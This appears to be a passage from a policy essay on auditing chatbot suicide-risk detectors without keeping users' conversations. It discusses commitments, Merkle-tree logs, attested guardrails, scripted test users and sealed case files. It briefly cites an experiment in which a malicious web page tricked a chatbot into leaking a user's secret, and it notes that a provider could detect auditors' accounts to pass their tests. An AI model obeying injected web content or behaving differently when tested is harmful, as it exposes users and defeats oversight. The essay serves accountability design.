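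A provider could avoid much of this uncertainty by asking users in advance. Apple and Google already let people choose who can access their account data after they die. A chatbot could offer the same choice separately from Trusted Contact, because someone may want a friend to check on them without letting that friend read their chats. If a user holds their own key, the app could give the chosen person a copy. A user who refuses should be able to keep their conversations private after death, even if that leaves their family with unanswered questions.

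### When the user is a child

Parents have a stronger claim to know about a living child, but OpenAI does not let them read the conversations. Under OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. Safety notifications are then on by default. If reviewers see signs of acute distress, the parent receives an alert that the teenager's activity may indicate a serious self-harm concern, with links to support. Either can unlink the accounts, but the parent is notified if the teenager does. The alerts stop when the teenager turns 18, who would then have to set up Trusted Contact instead.

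These alerts may not be reliable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that they had failed. Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, called the controls a good starting point in 2025, but after testing ChatGPT for Teens it rated the product an unacceptable risk in October 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

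Matthew Raine has described reading his son Adam's chatbot conversations after Adam's death. In Senate testimony quoted in *Critics slam OpenAI’s parental controls while users rage, “Treat us like adults”*, he accused the chatbot of having "groomed" Adam to take his own life. But giving every parent that access while the child is alive would let some parents read what their children had confided about them. If the child held the record instead, a parent who wanted to hide abuse could take the phone and delete it.

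Children may also need their records for longer than adults do. In California, a person injured as a child usually has until the age of 20 to sue. Adam's Law requires providers to preserve some conversations for at least three years. If a child was harmed at 13, a provider could lawfully delete the chats when the child was 16, four years before the deadline. The provider could offer the young person a copy before deleting its own.

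## Audit records that do not contain conversations

Records that users hold can help a therapist or a court, but a regulator can't inspect everyone's phone to find out whether a provider's detector works. The provider has to keep something that an auditor can check. It does not need to keep conversations, because the auditor's questions are mostly about the detector:

| What the auditor asks | Least data that answers it |
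|---|---|
| Did the detector run? | A record of every check, including those that found nothing |
| Which version ran? | A version number in each record, and a stored copy of that version |
| What did it do? | The category it chose and the action that followed |
| Are the reported totals true? | A log whose records the auditor can count, and receipts that users can compare with it |
| How often did it miss? | Test conversations with known answers |

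The closest published design concerns refusals, not distress. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes a standard format for recording when an AI system declines a request. The system logs an attempt before any safety check begins, then logs one outcome: a refusal, generated content or an error. If an attempt has no outcome, the auditor knows that something is missing or unfinished. A wellbeing version would also need an outcome for showing a helpline, since a chatbot can do that without refusing anything. The October 2026 draft lists no known outside implementations, and no court or regulator has accepted such records as evidence.

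### One record

Suppose a user writes "I don't want to wake up tomorrow" at 21:40 and the app shows a helpline banner. The provider could log this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 4 December 2026, between 21:00 and 22:00 |
| Detector | Version 3.2 |
| Category | Possible suicidal intent |
| Action | Helpline banner |
| Commitment | 64 letters and digits, starting 9f3a |

The record contains no account number. The commitment is a fingerprint that ties it to one conversation without revealing the text:

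commitment = HMAC-SHA256(*r*, conversation)

Here *r* is a random 256-bit number, and HMAC-SHA256 is a standard function that combines it with the text. Changing one letter of the conversation changes the result completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different conversation that gives the same result.

The server computes the commitment while it still has the text in memory. It sends *r* and a signed copy of the record to the user's app, then deletes its own copy of *r*. The app immediately repeats the calculation, so it detects any false commitment from the provider.

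If the user later sues, they give an expert the saved conversation, *r* and the signed record. The expert recalculates the commitment. A match proves that this is the text the provider committed to, so neither side can substitute a different version. The record also shows what the provider did about the conversation.

Without *r*, anyone with access to the log could guess short messages. They could compute ordinary fingerprints for a billion likely messages, including "I want to die", within seconds on a graphics card and look for matches. Kamimura's format stores ordinary fingerprints, and Kamimura suggests limiting access, the rate of queries and how long records are kept. A random number protects users better, because an attacker would have to try about 10⁷⁷ possible values of *r* for every message.

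*Messenger Secret Conversations* (2016) describes a similar scheme that Facebook built for reporting abuse in encrypted chats. The sender's phone creates the random number and the commitment. Facebook can't read the message, but it stamps the commitment with the sender, the recipient and the time. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook the text, the random number and the stamp, and Facebook checks that they match.

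Chatbot conversations are more complicated because users edit earlier prompts, regenerate replies and delete chats. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links each question and answer to the one before, combines all the branches and chats into one fingerprint for the account, and has both the user and the server sign it. This added only 0.9% to the space needed for 21 KB of text. Xing and colleagues argue that courts need such a system because screenshots are easy to forge, and because evidence in cases such as the Raines' otherwise depends on seized devices or trust in the company's logs. But a fingerprint that changes whenever an account is active could show the provider when each person chats. For wellbeing records, it would be safer to leave the account out and have the user's app keep track of which records are theirs.

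A single commitment to the whole conversation also forces the user to reveal all of it to prove any part. *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (2025) presents a way to reveal chosen messages and prove their content and order. A user could show a court three messages about suicide without the twenty about their marriage, though the other side might reasonably ask what the missing messages said.

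### Checking one record among a million

A provider could quietly delete an embarrassing record unless the log makes changes visible. A Merkle tree makes them visible by reducing all the records to a single fingerprint, called the root, which changes if any record changes. The provider computes a fingerprint of each record, joins the fingerprints in pairs, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and repeats until only one remains. For a million records, this takes 20 rounds.

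A tree of a million records has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. To check one record, the auditor needs only the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, which adds up to 640 bytes. The auditor combines these with the record's own fingerprint, level by level, and checks that the result equals the root, without anyone having to see any other record.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public logs of this kind for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A wellbeing log should publish only its root hashes, because even records without text could identify someone.

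The provider also has to deposit each root somewhere the provider can't change it, such as with a regulator. Otherwise it could alter a record and rebuild the tree. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes this point about any log that its operator alone controls, and *Mandato* (2026) proposes that an outside service timestamp the roots at regular intervals.

Each root should come with a count of the records. *PerceptFence* (2026), a prototype for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, logs its decisions without the screen's text and links each entry to the one before. The links reveal edits, but the log would still pass the check if someone cut entries off the end or emptied it.

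A crash could also lose a record if the chatbot replies before the log has saved it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) treats the moment when a log confirms it has saved a decision as the main design problem, since Merkle trees are well established. Waiting for that confirmation need not slow the chatbot much. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that must log any user data before sending it outside secure hardware. Each entry took 43 milliseconds on average, and the log could save about 877 a second, or 76 million a day. A very large chatbot would need several such logs.

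### Whether the log is true

An auditor can count the records marked "helpline banner" and compare the total with the figure the provider gave the state. Even if the two match, the provider may have left the same referrals out of both. Kamimura acknowledges that removing a logged attempt together with its outcome keeps the counts balanced, and that a system can avoid logging an event at all.

Users' signed records can expose referrals missing from the log, because each app can request proof that its own record is there. If the provider left out 1% of referrals at random and 300 referred users checked, there would be a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Invented records are harder to catch because nobody is looking for them.

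An auditor also has to take the provider's word for the version number unless the detector runs in secure hardware with attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used such hardware to produce a signed proof that a particular open-source safety filter had processed a particular exchange. The proof correctly failed in every test where they altered the filter, the reply or the proof itself. The secure hardware made the system 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one.

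One of the filters Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. A provider could therefore have a valid proof that its detector processed a suicidal message, but no sign that the detector had failed to flag it. They warn developers not to advertise such proofs as evidence of safety.

### Missed cases and scripted test users

No log can show how many cases a detector misses. If the provider logs only flags, a miss leaves no record. If it logs every check, a miss leaves the same "nothing found" record as a chat about recipes. In the earlier example of a million users, the 150 people the detector missed would be hidden among the roughly 989,000 it did not flag.

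Scripted test users solve this problem because the auditor knows the right answer beforehand. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test in which clinicians write personas and language models play them in conversations with a chatbot. Some personas are acutely suicidal, some only hint at it, and others show no risk. The test scores whether the chatbot detects the risk and then asks about it directly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* tested nine chatbots with 30 simulated users, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities with one of six things a user might want, such as approval for a risky decision.

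These tests assess the chatbot's replies, so they can't always show whether the detector or the chatbot caused a bad reply. If test users received signed records like everyone else, the auditor could tell whether the detector had missed the risk or the chatbot had ignored a correct label.

Suppose the detector catches every one of *n* independent test cases. If its true miss rate for such cases is *p*, the chance of this happening is

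(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the true miss rate is *p* = 1%, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* = 300 tests is 4.9%. An auditor who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 30 tests give about 10% and 3,000 give 0.1%. A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%.

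The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. To show that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of ordinary conversations, an auditor would need to test it on about 3,000 of them and find no false flags. This test matters because the false-alarm rate largely determines whether most of a detector's flags are right.

The tests have to be independent, and tests with simulated users often aren't. VERA-MH runs five conversations for each persona, so 60 personas would produce 300 conversations. If the detector always gave the same result for all five of a persona's conversations, the 300 would count as only 60 tests, and the limit would rise to nearly 5%.

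More importantly, the result applies only to cases like those in the test. If only 30 of the 300 test users expressed passive suicidal thoughts, a detector that caught all 30 could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10% for such users. These cases are the hardest to detect, and simulated users may not portray them well. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians reviewed VERA-MH conversations and found that the simulated user's level of risk usually matched the instructions. How openly the user disclosed that risk matched exactly only a minority of the time, though most mismatches were off by just one category. An auditor should therefore have clinicians check the conversations before counting them as tests of subtle hints.

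A provider could also cheat by recognising the auditor's accounts and using a better detector on them. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for checking which language model a company is really running, has the auditor pose as an ordinary customer and reveal their identity only after receiving the reply. The company must then prove how it produced that reply, using data it can delete if no auditor asks for it. An auditor could use test users in the same way, and should repeat the tests after every update to the detector.

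### When an auditor needs real conversations

Tests with scripted users can't show what happened to a particular real user, or reveal a kind of distress that nobody thought to script. Learning either requires a person or a program to read real conversations.

A sealed case file is an encrypted copy of a conversation that people can open only under set conditions, such as a request from the user or an inquiry into a death. The nearest example in use is Anthropic's 30-day store of conversations with business customers of its most powerful models, which approved reviewers can open after a flag. But Anthropic sets and enforces the conditions itself, and it built the store to catch misuse.

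Shiina and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement with invented data. A malicious web page tricked a chatbot into leaking a user's secret, and the user found the leak in the log. In a separate session, the same language model acted as an investigator and read the saved conversation inside the secure hardware. It sent the provider a report that explained the cause but left out the secret. The system logged that report too, so the user could read what the provider had received. Similarly, a coroner could ask whether a chatbot had offered a helpline after someone described a suicide plan, and receive only the answer and a date. The model could be wrong, though, and the coroner could not check its answer without the text. A serious failure of the servers holding the keys could also make every saved conversation unreadable.

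A stronger model could reread a random sample of unflagged conversations inside secure hardware and release only a noisy count of suspected misses, much as Lagzdin and Ramage suggest for Recorder's summaries. This would reveal less about individuals, but for suicide risk the model would have to be extremely accurate. In a sample of 100,000 unflagged users from the earlier example, about 15 would be real misses, and a reviewer with 99.9% specificity would wrongly count about 100 others.

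Outside inspectors can look for problems that no log covers, such as an error file that contains users' messages. They can read the code, watch the detector run and check that deletion works. But they see the system only during their visit, and the provider knows they are there. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that neither company published an independent audit of the design when it announced its new monitoring system for businesses. The Imperial College audit of Anthropic's research data tested whether anyone could identify users, but it did not test whether a detector worked.

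Only scripted users have had much use in checking how chatbots handle distress:

| Method | Nearest example | Tried for wellbeing monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| Log without conversations | Draft standard for AI refusals | No known example |
| Commitments that users can open | Abuse reports in Facebook Messenger | No known example |
| Scripted test users | Simulated patients | Yes, but mainly to judge replies |
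| Sealed case files | Anthropic's store for detecting misuse | No known example |
| Sampled review in secure hardware | Topic counts from Google's Recorder | No known example |
| Outside inspection | Privacy audit by Imperial College | Adam's Law requires child-safety audits by 2029 |

### Timing, court orders and lost text

Even a rounded time can identify someone if few people use the service. A chatbot with a million weekly users and 11,335 flags a week would log about 67 flags an hour. At the same rate, an app with 10,000 weekly users would log fewer than one an hour, so an employee who could also see who was online at four in the morning might work out whose flag was recorded then. A small provider should round to the day or week.

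The order of the records can also reveal their timing. The provider can shuffle each batch before adding it to the log, but users then have to wait for proof that their record is there. Kamimura also warns that session numbers link a person's requests, so a wellbeing log should omit those numbers.

Courts and governments can demand the keys to sealed files. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) argues that any way into encrypted data that is built for a good purpose could also be used to track people. Splitting a key between two organisations in different countries would make it harder to demand the key in secret, but both could still be ordered to hand over their parts. A commitment is safer because the provider has neither the text nor *r* to hand over, though the user's phone may have both.

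A commitment can also harm the person it is meant to protect. If a controlling partner copies a chat from someone's phone, the victim can claim it is fake. But with *r* and a signed record, the partner could prove it is real. Facebook avoided this by stamping messages with a secret key, so that only Facebook can verify a report. A chatbot provider could do the same, but a court would then have to take the word of the company the user was suing. Letting an independent body verify records would be a reasonable compromise.

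A commitment is also useless to anyone who has lost the text. Nobody can recover a conversation from its fingerprint, and a version retyped from memory will not match if a single comma is different. After disappearing messages vanish from view, Facebook briefly keeps them on users' phones so that people can still report them. A chatbot app could likewise offer to save a temporary chat before deleting it, at least when the detector has flagged something. But if a user dies and the only copy is on a phone that the family can't unlock, the family would not know which of the million records was about that user.
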